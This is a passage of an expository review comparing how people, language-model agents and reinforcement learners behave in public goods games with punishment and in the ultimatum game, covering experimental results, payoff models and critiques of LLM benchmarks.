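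In the earlier example of a group with three full contributors and one free rider, the contributors earn 24 tokens each and the free rider earns 44, which is 12 more than it would have earned by contributing. If one contributor assigns 5 punishment points, the free rider drops to 29 and would have earned more by contributing. The punisher drops to 19, while the other two contributors keep their 24. If the free rider then contributes 20 tokens in the next round, the other three each gain 8 tokens, although only the punisher paid for the punishment.

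Punishing free riders is a second public good, because every contributor gains when someone does it and gains most when someone else pays for it. A selfish player would never punish in the last round, when punishment can no longer change anyone's behaviour. If all players were selfish and knew that the others were too, backward induction would rule out punishment in every earlier round as well, and the option to punish would make no difference to contributions.

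### Fines in Zurich

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds with the option to punish and ten without it. Unlike in the example, each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for the round, and the cost to the punisher rose from 1 token for one point to 30 for ten.

| Average contribution out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
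|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups reshuffled every round** | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| **Same four people throughout** | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round, 82.5% of the students in fixed groups contributed everything when punishment was possible, while 53% of the same students contributed nothing when it was not. Students mostly punished low contributors. In fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which took away about two thirds of their earnings for the round.

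Punishment in the reshuffled groups is harder to explain by self-interest, because a punisher was very unlikely to meet the same free rider again. Fehr and Gächter followed this up in 2002 with *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*. As Sigmund (2007) describes the experiment, people played six rounds without punishment and then six with it. Contributions fell in the first part and rose in the second, even when players knew that they would never meet the same person twice. A punisher in such a game can turn a free rider into a contributor, but only other people benefit. Elster (2005) points out that the punishment is therefore altruistic in its consequences, though not necessarily in its motive. Fehr and Gächter explain it by the anger that contributors feel at free riding.

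### Punishment of contributors in sixteen cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Players could give up 1 token to remove 3 from another group member. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds under each set of rules. The table gives average contributions in eight of the cities.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
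|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| **St. Gallen** | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| **Seoul** | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| **Melbourne** | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| **Samara** | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| **Muscat** | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| **Riyadh** | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| **Athens** | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though in some of them the evidence was weak, and made no significant difference in the other five. People punished free riders to a fairly similar extent everywhere. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, Herrmann and colleagues' term for punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. The more a city's students spent on it, the less they contributed on average (a rank correlation of −0.90).

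Revenge explains part of antisocial punishment. People who had lost tokens to punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next, and this effect was clearly significant in seven cities. When Nikiforakis gave people an explicit chance to strike back at those who had punished them, contributions declined about as fast as they do without punishment. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and more people considered tax evasion or fare dodging justifiable.

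Even in Boston, where punishment worked best, many people did not punish. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* sorted the same participants by their behaviour and found that 23 of the 56 never punished anyone and 25 punished only free riders.

These results make the human benchmark for punishment less certain than the one for the decline in contributions. Agents whose contributions don't rise when punishment becomes available behave unlike students in Boston, but they could resemble students in Athens. To match the Athens students, the agents would also have to punish contributors and take revenge.

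### Choosing a group that can punish

In an experiment published in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose in every round between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and a group without either option. At first most people avoided the group with sanctions, but nearly all eventually joined it. By round 20 its members were contributing almost everything, as Scientific American's *Threat of Punishment Is Key to Cooperation* reported, and contributions in the other group fell to zero a few rounds later. People who had just moved began punishing low contributors immediately, although it cost them money. One of the researchers said newcomers punish because doing so is common in the group.

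Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, rebuilt this game for language models. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and contributed up to 20 tokens. The program multiplied each group's pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among that group's members. Every agent received another 20 tokens, which those in the sanctioning group could spend on each other. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. Without punishment, each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

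With all seven agents in one group, a contributed token returns 1.6 / 7, or 0.23, to its owner. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens therefore gains 15.4. Six punishment points cancel that gain, so each of the other six members would need to spend only 1 token. To make contributing equally attractive through rewards, they would need to give the agent 16 points. They would also have to reward every contributor in every round, whereas they spend nothing on punishment as long as the threat of it works. However, a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while each punishment point destroys 4 tokens.

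| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | close to 0% (final rounds) |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning effort** | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
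| **o3-mini, medium** | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, low** | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

Llama-3.3-70B matched people's contributions and their preference for the group with sanctions. But people used about five punishments for every three rewards, while Llama used about one punishment for every 17 rewards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the best models reach the human result by a different mechanism.

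The ratio is weaker evidence for this than it looks. No Llama agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer, so the agents had little reason to punish. The people in the original experiment faced free riders until late in the game. A group of people who all contributed from the start might also have punished very little.

A low ratio also doesn't mean that Llama punished little in absolute terms. Contributions of 18.7 tokens should have earned each agent 51.2 tokens a round, but the agents earned 46.8. Since rewards leave the total unchanged, punishment must account for the missing 4.4 tokens, or about one punishment point per agent per round. If the ratio counts tokens, each agent must also have given away about 18 of its 20 extra tokens as rewards. GPT-4o's earnings fit a group that never punished.

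One Llama agent wrote that it contributed everything because this would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own. With a return of 0.23 per token, that is true only if the other members respond with enough rewards. Llama's human-like contributions may therefore rest partly on a misunderstanding of the payoffs, as some human contributions do, although one quoted explanation can't establish that. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions correctly wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

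The human figures come from 84 people in seven groups of 12, according to *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), who repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. Their sample would be a much larger benchmark. Most of the models played five times, but o1-preview and o3-mini with high effort played only once. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also conclude more broadly that training models to reason can make them less cooperative. They ran the games between January and March 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models, so these results don't show how current models would behave.

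### Lower contributions in small open models

Two experiments from 2026 also let language models punish each other, but they used small open models. The option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare. The largest fall was 53% of the endowment, with punishment priced as it was in the sixteen cities.

In the typical model, the agents did punish, in 97% of runs, and spent 2.5 tokens per agent per round on it. Including the fines, punishment reduced earnings by 10 tokens per agent, while cooperation can add at most 12. Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between spending and the change in contributions across 11 models. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished, and their contributions did not change.

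Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents react to punishment in the opposite way to people. The correlation between more punishment and lower contributions is consistent with this, but it would also appear if falling contributions led the agents to punish more. The two models that never punished provide little evidence, because their contributions also stayed constant in the game without punishment. Several of the other models, including Gemma 2 9B, already contributed nearly everything by the final round of that game. They had little room to contribute more, which can explain why punishment didn't raise their contributions but can't explain any decrease.

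Contributions can fall similarly among people. Paál and Bereczkei (2015), in *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, studied 80 people in a strongly competitive version of the game. Contributions declined steadily despite the option to punish, and the amount people contributed had no significant effect on how much they were punished. They punished each other to gain a higher rank. A researcher could test whether the models were also competing by checking whether they punished members who had earned more than they had or members who had contributed too little.

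Teo examined whom agents based on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models punished. At every model size, average contributions in the final round were between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens lower with punishment than without it. For humans, Teo puts the effect of punishment at a rise of about 12 tokens. In the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, group members who contributed more received more punishment. The model with 32 billion parameters punished low contributors more, as people in Boston do, and the other two sizes showed almost no pattern.

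Teo regards this targeting as a secondary result, and it looks unstable. The agents with 7 billion parameters punished low contributors more in the first round, but high contributors more over the whole game. When Teo's program could not read a reply, it recorded a decision not to punish, so the agents may have punished more often than the data show.

Teo also found no sign of revenge, since how much punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to how much it gave in the next. However, the published prompt for the punishment decision lists only what each member contributed in the current round, so an agent that received only this text had no record of earlier punishment. The published prompts for the contribution decision don't mention punishment either, so the agents could at most have noticed that their earnings were lower than expected. People in the human experiments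 knew before contributing that others could fine them. Teo's results therefore provide little evidence on whether the threat of punishment would deter these models.

### What a match reached by other means is worth

Llama-3.3-70B's 18.7 tokens match human contributions well enough to predict how much a group will contribute under exactly these rules, but they are much less useful for predicting what would happen if the rules changed. If a researcher removed the option to reward, or raised the price of a punishment point from 1 token to 3, human contributions would depend on whether enough people were still willing to punish, while Llama's might depend on the rewards or on neither kind of sanction.

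Relying on rewards may even be an advantage for someone who wants agents to cooperate, since rewards destroy nothing. The risk is that a free rider joins the group. Researchers could test this by replacing one of the seven agents with a program that never contributes. If the others keep rewarding each other and don't punish the program, it will keep benefiting from free riding, and their high contributions will have depended on nobody trying to exploit them. If they do punish it, their low punishment ratio came from a lack of free riders.

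Punishment could influence an agent by making free riding less profitable or by conveying the group's disapproval. People respond to both. When experimenters let members assign points that express disapproval but cost the recipient nothing, contributions still rise, though by less than with real fines. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that cities may differ in how ashamed people feel when others punish them for contributing little. But the financial loss matters too, because contributions in Zurich dropped as soon as Fehr and Gächter removed the option to punish.

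The same separation is possible with agents. In one condition, low contributors would receive disapproval points that leave their earnings unchanged. In another, they would lose the same number of tokens as under a fine, but the prompt would attribute the loss to a random draw. An agent that raises its contribution only after disapproval is responding to the message. Teo compared four names for the same fine, including "fee" and "punishment", and found no consistent effect on contributions. Every version took tokens from the target, so the comparison can't show how the models would respond to disapproval alone.

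Scripted partners could also enforce an unusual norm, for example by fining everyone who contributes more than 5 tokens. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* points out that human groups sometimes enforce harmful rules. Small fines would work best, because a large fine would make obeying profitable regardless of what the agent believed about the norm. If the fine for each token above 5 were small and an agent still reduced its contribution to 5, it would be following the group's rule. An agent that simply favours generous contributions would be more likely to pay the fine.

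Researchers could study agents as punishers by varying how many of the scripted partners cooperate. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* used this method with people in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that punishes free riders even when they are the majority is enforcing cooperation, while one that punishes whoever is in the minority is enforcing conformity and would punish the only contributor in a group of free riders.

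## Offers and rejections in the ultimatum game

Rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game is also a form of costly punishment. A responder who turns down 20 points out of 100 gives up 20 to take 80 away from the proposer. A responder who turns down 40 gives up twice as much to take away only 60.

### Offers and rejections in ordinary experiments

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Bin Tareaf's human averages, an offer of 40% of the sum and a rejection rate of 16%, come from this paper. In the oldest experiment in the pool, run by Guth and colleagues in 1982, players divided sums of between 4 and 10 German marks. Proposers offered 36.7% on average, and responders rejected about one offer in ten, including an offer of 1.20 marks out of 4.

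People can reject unfair offers often even when the overall rejection rate is only 16%, because few offers are unfair. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that university students most often offer half, and that they reject offers of 20% about half the time. Even a selfish proposer therefore has a reason to be generous. Offering 20 points out of 100 earns the proposer 80 about half the time, or 40 on average, while an equal split earns an almost certain 50.

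The dictator game is the same except that the responder can't reject the offer, so it gives an idea of how much of the generosity in the ultimatum game is caution about rejection. Students in the dictator game give between 20% and 30% on average, and the most common gift is nothing.

Both human averages also depend on how experimenters run the game. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher when responders had to state their acceptance threshold in advance than when they reacted to an actual offer. Proposers offered about 3 points more in their first game than after some practice. The pool also excludes experiments with imaginary money, which language-model agents usually play for.

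Differences between parts of the world looked fairly modest in these data. Offers did not differ significantly between regions. Compared with the eastern United States, the rejection rate was about 7 percentage points lower in the western states and about 13 points higher in Asia, although the evidence for the Asian difference was weak. But 28 of the 75 results came from the United States, and experimenters who compared countries usually tested one city in each. One such study found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse.

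### Fifteen small-scale societies

Henrich and colleagues extended the game from the usual student samples to 15 small-scale societies whose members live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming. Each of the 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for a stake of at least a day's wages. The table shows eight of the societies.

| | Average offer | Offers rejected | Rejected among offers of 20% or less |
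|---|---|---|---|
| **Lamalera (Indonesia)** | 57% | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |
| **Aché (Paraguay)** | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| **Au (Papua New Guinea)** | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| **Gnau (Papua New Guinea)** | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| **Tsimane (Bolivia)** | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| **Hadza (Tanzania)** | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| **Machiguenga (Peru)** | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| **Quichua (Ecuador)** | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

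The responders in Lamalera answered offers that the experimenter had invented, which averaged 30%, because the real ones were so high.

More than three quarters of Machiguenga offers were below 30%, yet responders rejected only one. The Au and Gnau rejected offers above 50% almost as often as offers below it. Offers varied even within a single society. The Hadza offered 40% in a large camp and 27% in a small one.

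Average offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from cooperating in daily life. Age, sex and wealth did not consistently explain what individuals did. In about half the societies, responders behaved roughly as self-interested players would. The smallest possible offer, which a self-interested proposer would make, was not common in any society.

The phrase "human-like" can therefore describe very different agents. One that offers 26% and accepts almost any offer plays like the Machiguenga, while one that offers 40% and rejects half of all 20% offers plays like a student in Pittsburgh or Ljubljana. But an agent that rejects everything is unlike any group in either data set, since none rejected more than 40% of its offers.

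### Why people turn down money

The weighted sum of both players' earnings that Mei and colleagues fitted to their players can't explain a rejection. Rejecting an offer reduces both players' earnings to zero, so a player who places positive value on both would accept every offer.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different utility function in 1999, based on a dislike of inequality. If a player earns *x* and the other player earns *y*, the outcome is worth

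$$U = x-\alpha\max(y-x,\,0)-\beta\max(x-y,\,0)$$

Here α is how much the player dislikes each point they are behind, and β is how much they dislike each point they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at most α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β is below 1, so they would never destroy their own money just to reduce a lead.

Suppose the sum is 1 and the proposer offers a share *s* below one half. A responder who accepts gets *s* while the proposer keeps 1 − *s*, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Accepting is therefore worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). Rejecting is worth 0, because both players get nothing. The responder accepts if

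$$s-\alpha(1-2s)\ge 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad s\ge\frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

The acceptance threshold is zero for a responder with an α of 0, one quarter for an α of 0.5, and one third for an α of 1. It stays below one half however large α is, because an equal split gives neither player less than the other.

The formula also gives α from a responder's threshold *s*, as *s*/(1 − 2*s*). If half of all students refuse an offer of 20%, the median student has an α of about one third. Bin Tareaf uses one third of the sum as the human threshold. A responder with that threshold would have an α of 1 and so mind being behind three times as much as the median student.

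In this theory the rejection threshold is a share of the sum, so it should be the same for $10 and for $400. This is roughly right, and some American responders still refuse 20% of $400. In the pooled experiments, rejections fell by about half a percentage point for each extra percentage point offered. Raising the sum by 1% of annual GDP per head, or about $180 in the United States, lowered rejections by one percentage point.

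Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion does not explain why some Au and Gnau responders reject offers of more than half. A responder who accepts 60% of the sum gets 20% of the sum more than the proposer, so the model gives acceptance a utility of 0.6 − 0.2β, where β measures the responder's dislike of being ahead. Rejection gives a utility of zero, so the responder would refuse only if β were above 3, and Fehr and Schmidt limit β to 1.

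Reciprocity is a rival explanation, in which a responder may refuse a low offer to punish the proposer's greed, whatever they think of the resulting inequality. If a random draw sets the offer, inequity aversion predicts just as many rejections because it depends only on the final payoffs, while reciprocity predicts fewer because nobody has been greedy. Sally Blount made this comparison in 1995 and found that people accepted smaller shares from a random draw than from a proposer who stood to gain. So α partly measures how responders react to the proposer's intentions.

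Learning could also help explain rejections. In Roth and Erev's account, responders learn only slowly to accept small offers because rejecting them costs so little. But three quarters of the pooled results come from people's first or only game, when they have had no chance to learn, and experience made no significant difference to rejection rates. Learning therefore explains how proposers adjust their offers better than it explains why responders refuse them.

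### What language models offer

Researchers at first mostly tested whether a model resembled people at all. According to Teo's survey, Aher and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT models broadly reproduced the human pattern. In 2024, Kitadai and colleagues found that agents with better reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution than to human results. Developers have since replaced those models, so these findings are mainly of historical interest.

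Teo concludes from the survey that language models make more equal offers than people and reject fewer unfair ones. The rare rejections fit Teo's argument that models retrieve textbook solutions, but the equal offers don't, because in the textbook solution the proposer offers almost nothing.

Affonso tested newer models and found that Anthropic's models offered between 40% and 50%, around or somewhat above the human average. OpenAI's newest models offered less, although Affonso does not say how much less. The models differed in the same way in the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100. Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more.

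As in the prisoner's dilemma, the comparison with people is loose, because Affonso's ultimatum games apparently lasted ten rounds, while the human average mostly reflects people's first or only game. With the same partner throughout, a responder can refuse a low offer hoping for a better one next time, so even a selfish proposer has more reason to be generous. Affonso also doesn't report which offers the models refused.

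In SILICA, the proposer and the responder were copies of the same model. Average offers ranged from 20% for R1-Distill to 60% for Qwen2.5-7B, and seven of the twelve models averaged within 3 percentage points of an equal split. Only Qwen2.5-14B, at 40%, passed Bin Tareaf's equivalence test. If the small-scale societies were the benchmark, the result would look very different, because eight of the twelve model averages lie between the Quichua and Lamalera averages.

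A model's offer of half is also hard to interpret. It may reflect a preference for fairness, a prediction that the partner would reject a smaller offer, or only the number that most often follows a description of this game in the training data.

### Making rejection worth 40 points

Bin Tareaf's fixed schedule consists of twenty games at each of nine offers: 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points. The models played this schedule in both the ordinary game and an altered one, where rejecting an offer earned the responder a fixed 40 points. In the altered game, a responder who cares only about points should reject any offer below 40 and accept any offer above it. At 40, both choices earn the same.

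Five hypothetical responders show why the altered game is needed. The one who dislikes inequality has α = 1 and β = 0.25. The calculation assumes that a proposer still gets nothing after a rejection.

| Responder | Offers refused when rejection pays nothing | Offers refused when rejection pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cares only about points** | None | 10 to 37 |
| **Dislikes inequality** | 10 to 33 | 10 to 40 |
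| **Has memorised "refuse less than a third"** | 10 to 33 | 10 to 33 |
| **Accepts everything** | None | None |
| **Rejects everything** | All | All |

If every proposer offered 50, the overall rejection rate would identify only the responder that rejects everything. The full schedule with ordinary payoffs distinguishes more responders, but it can't separate one that dislikes inequality from one that follows a memorised rule, since both reject the same offers. It also can't separate a responder that has worked out that any offer beats nothing from one that simply accepts every offer. When rejection pays 40, all five responders behave differently from one another.

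The threshold for each of the twelve models is the highest offer it refused, so the correct threshold in the altered game is 37.

| Model | Average offer as proposer | Response when rejection paid 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill** | 20% | Refused 10 to 37, accepted 40 and above |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 60% | Threshold rose from 33 to 40 |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 50% | Threshold rose from 25 to 33 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 49% | Went from no threshold to one at 30 |
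| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 40% | Threshold fell from 33 to 10 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 51% | Threshold fell from 50 to 45 |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 50% | Threshold did not move |
| **Qwen1.5-7B** | 50% | Threshold did not move |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 22% | Threshold did not move |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 22% | Accepted everything, as before |
| **Phi-3 mini** | 49% | Rejected too irregularly to have a threshold |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 47% | Rejected too irregularly to have a threshold |

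Bin Tareaf counts R1-Distill as the only model that set its threshold correctly for the payoffs. It made the more profitable choice in 98% of games, compared with 61% for the typical model. Rejecting is more profitable for six of the nine offers, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 67%, and a high score alone is not evidence that a model has understood the payoffs.

R1-Distill was also the only reasoning model in the test. Bin Tareaf had switched off the Qwen3 models' option to reason before answering, so some of them might have done better with it on. R1-Distill responded correctly to the payoffs but still did not resemble people, as its offers were the lowest of all.

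Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. In the ordinary game, this behaviour would have looked rational, or like that of the Tsimane. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B made the opposite mistake, refusing practically every offer even when refusing earned nothing. Judged only by their overall rejection rates in the altered game, these two models would have seemed to respond to the payoffs.

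Qwen2.5-14B shows most clearly how averages can mislead. It offered 40%, exactly the human mean, and rejected offers of up to about a third in the ordinary game, so it looked human on both of the usual measures. But when rejection earned it 40 points, it became less willing to reject, and accepted 20 points instead of 40. Neither self-interest nor a dislike of inequality would produce that change.

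Bin Tareaf's judgement that Qwen2.5-7B moved its threshold in the right direction without reaching the correct value seems too harsh. A threshold of 40 means that it also refused offers of 40 points, but it lost nothing by this because it received 40 points either way. The hypothetical responder who dislikes inequality would also move from 33 to 40. But a dislike of being behind can't explain Qwen2.5-7B's play in both roles, because as a proposer it gave away 60% of the sum, leaving itself 20 points behind a partner who would have accepted half.

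Qwen3-32B is Bin Tareaf's clearest example of a model using a memorised number. It had no threshold in the ordinary game, but when rejecting paid 40 points it adopted one of 30 points, close to the third of the sum that Bin Tareaf takes as the human threshold. It therefore accepted offers of 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points less than rejecting would have.

Qwen3-32B's move from nothing to 30 could also be a partial response to the payoffs rather than memory, which is how Bin Tareaf describes Qwen3-14B's move to 33. A model that had memorised the human threshold should show it in the ordinary game, the version the published experiments describe. Qwen3-32B showed it only after rejection became profitable, so it did respond to the incentive, if imprecisely.

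The altered game used only one payment for rejection, 40 points, which is too close to the human threshold to show whether Qwen3-32B has memorised a number or is responding imprecisely to the payoffs. Researchers could repeat the schedule with rejection worth 20 points and then 60, adding offers above 50. A memorised threshold should stay near 30 in both versions, while one based on the payoffs should fall when rejection is worth 20 and rise when it is worth 60. People would need to play these versions too, because SILICA's human figures come only from the ordinary game, and some people would probably reject offers above 40 points to avoid an unequal split.

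## Reinforcement learners compared with people

A language model that offers half the sum may have learned to do so from descriptions of the ultimatum game in its training text. Reinforcement learners don't train on text, so this explanation doesn't apply to them. Their goals are also easier to identify, because researchers choose the reward. If a learner with a purely selfish reward behaves like people, then concern for others isn't needed to produce that behaviour.

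### Fair offers from a selfish learner

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, compared payoff learners with people in three games. They call a learner's running score for a strategy its propensity. If the learner uses strategy *k* in round *t* and earns *x*, then

$$q_k(t+1)=q_k(t)+x \qquad\qquad p_k(t)=\frac{q_k(t)}{\sum_j q_j(t)}$$

where *q* is the propensity and *p* is the probability of using the strategy. The propensities of all other strategies stay the same.

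In the simplified ultimatum game, two players divide 10 points. The proposer demands between 1 and 9 points, and the responder's strategy is the highest demand it will accept. Suppose both start with a total propensity of 10, spread evenly, so that each of the nine strategies has an 11% chance of being chosen. A proposer who demands 5 and gets it becomes 41% likely to demand 5 again, because that strategy now has 6.11 of the 15 points of propensity. A responder who accepts a demand of 9 earns 1 point, which raises the chance of using the same strategy to just 19%.

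A rejection adds nothing to either player's propensities. When a responder rejects a 9–1 split, the proposer misses out on 9 points and the responder on 1, so proposers stop making such demands before responders learn to accept them. Responders then rarely see very low offers and have little opportunity to learn to accept them.

Roth and Erev tested the rule on an earlier experiment in four countries, where people played ten rounds against changing opponents. They took the starting propensities from people's choices in the first two rounds and ran 100 simulations per country. The table shows the results for one version of the rule, in which strategies next to a successful one also gain a little and old payoffs gradually count for less.

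| | People's most common demand, round 1 | People's most common demand, round 10 | Simulations whose most common demand was above 50%, round 10 | Same, round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Israel** | 50% | 60% | 49% | 94% |
| **Japan** | 50% | 55% and 60% | 16% | 52% |
| **United States** | 50% | 50% | 10% | 64% |
| **Slovenia** | 50% | 50% | 1% | 31% |

The rule correctly predicts the most change in Israel and the least in Slovenia. It does less well for Japan, where people had raised their demands by round ten but most simulated groups had not. Part of that gap may come from the simplified game, which allows demands only in steps of 10% and so can't show a rise to 55%.

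The other two games are better evidence for the rule, because a rule that always predicted fairness would have failed them. In one, nine buyers bid for an object from a single seller. In the other, two players can each contribute to a public good, but only the larger contribution counts. Both games, like the ultimatum game, have a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which one player gets nearly everything, but here both people and the learners moved towards it quickly. By round 100, the equilibrium price was the most common one in every simulated market.

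In five very long simulations with random starting propensities, the version in the table eventually moved from fair offers to the extreme demand of 9, but this took up to a million rounds. Roth and Erev argue that a rule's predictions for the first ten to a hundred rounds may matter more than such long-run results, because conditions rarely stay the same long enough to observe the long run.

A more serious limitation is that the rule can explain how fair offers survive among selfish players, but not why people make them in the first place. Half was already the most common demand in round one, and Roth and Erev started their learners from this pattern. When they used random initial propensities instead, simulated proposers could settle on almost any demand.

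### Learning from forgone payoffs

A payoff learner does not use information about what it could have earned by acting differently. People often have this information. For example, a contributor to a public good can calculate that keeping the tokens would have paid more, without ever having tried it.

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, added these forgone payoffs. In their rule, each strategy has an attraction *A*, which is updated after every round:

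$$A_j(t)=\frac{\phi\,N(t-1)\,A_j(t-1)+w_j\,\pi_j(t)}{N(t)} \qquad\qquad N(t)=\rho\,N(t-1)+1$$

Here π is what strategy *j* earned, or would have earned against the other players' actual choices. The weight *w* is 1 for the strategy the player used and a fixed number between 0 and 1 for the others. *N* measures accumulated experience, and φ and ρ determine how quickly old attractions and old experience fade, respectively. Players are more likely to choose strategies with higher attractions.

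If forgone payoffs have no weight and ρ is 0, the rule becomes a form of payoff learning. If they have full weight and ρ equals φ, it becomes belief learning, in which a player predicts the others' moves from their past choices and favours whatever would earn most against them. Camerer and Ho estimated the weight at around 0.5 in three sets of experimental data, so people seem to fall between the two. Their rule was generally better than either special case at predicting choices it had not been fitted to, although belief learning did better in some games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Ho, Camerer and Chong later reduced the rule to a single parameter in *The Economics of Learning Models*, and this version predicted play in new games equally well.

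In the prisoner's dilemma, the weight determines whether mutual cooperation reinforces itself. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a round of mutual cooperation adds 3 points to the case for cooperating. The case for defecting gains the 5 points that defecting would have earned, multiplied by the weight. At a weight of 0.5 that is 2.5 points, so mutual cooperation slightly reinforces itself. Above 0.6, it strengthens the case for defecting more. The estimate of 0.5 comes from other kinds of game, however, so it doesn't show whether people's weight in a prisoner's dilemma is above or below 0.6.

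Learning rules that use forgone payoffs are harder to apply to the ultimatum game. A responder who rejects 1 point knows what accepting would have earned, but a proposer whose demand of 9 is rejected can't tell whether a demand of 8 would have succeeded. Roth and Erev excluded learning rules that need information about forgone payoffs.

The payoff learner in SILICA's public goods game probably performed poorly in part because it ignored forgone payoffs. Its contributions fell by only 3 percentage points in ten rounds. Every contribution earns something, so the learner reinforces whatever it tries. If it treats each contribution from 0 to 20 as a separate strategy, it can't try even half of them in ten rounds. A learner that counted forgone payoffs would reinforce free riding in every round, and by more than any other contribution it hadn't made.

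The same payoff learner looked much more human in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Bin Tareaf reports that it cooperated in 42% of rounds, inside the human range of 20% to 50% that all twelve language models missed. But a program that tossed a coin would cooperate 50% of the time, at the upper edge of that range. A payoff learner with equal starting scores begins by choosing either action with equal probability, so it could reach 42% after learning very little.

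### Moody conditional cooperation

In some experiments, people play the prisoner's dilemma with several neighbours on a network and make one choice that applies to all of them. Many people in these games cooperate more after their neighbours have cooperated, but mainly if they themselves cooperated in the last round. After defecting, they mostly defect again, whatever their neighbours did. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation.

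Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, describe it with three numbers. If *x* is the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round, the chance of cooperating now is

$$\begin{cases} q & \text{after defecting}\\ p\,x+r & \text{after cooperating}\end{cases}$$

They cite at least five experiments that found this pattern, including one at a fair in Barcelona with participants aged 17 to 87.

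Cimini and Sánchez then simulated populations of players with different values of *q*, *p* and *r*, and tried seven rules for changing these values. Under five of the rules, players copied others, and each run usually ended with one surviving set of values, which differed between runs. Under a sixth rule, players calculated the best reply to their neighbours' last moves, and everyone ended up defecting.

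Only the seventh rule, a form of reinforcement learning, reproduced the human results. Each player had an aspiration level, a payoff it treated as good enough, and became more likely to repeat actions that earned at least that much. When the aspiration level was between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, about 30% of players cooperated, and the three values settled near those measured in people. The shape of the network made no difference, as in the human experiments.

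However, every simulated player was a moody conditional cooperator from the start, and learning only adjusted its three parameters. The result shows that aspiration learning can sustain the pattern, but not that it creates it.

Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) removed that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*. Their learners had no information about other players' moves and no rule for responding to them. They only became more likely to repeat an action if it had earned more than the aspiration level, and less likely if it hadn't.

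For example, suppose a player has four neighbours, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the aspiration level is 1.75 points per neighbour.

| Neighbours who cooperated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earnings per neighbour after cooperating** | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| **Effect on the chance of cooperating** | Falls | Falls | Falls | Rises | Rises |
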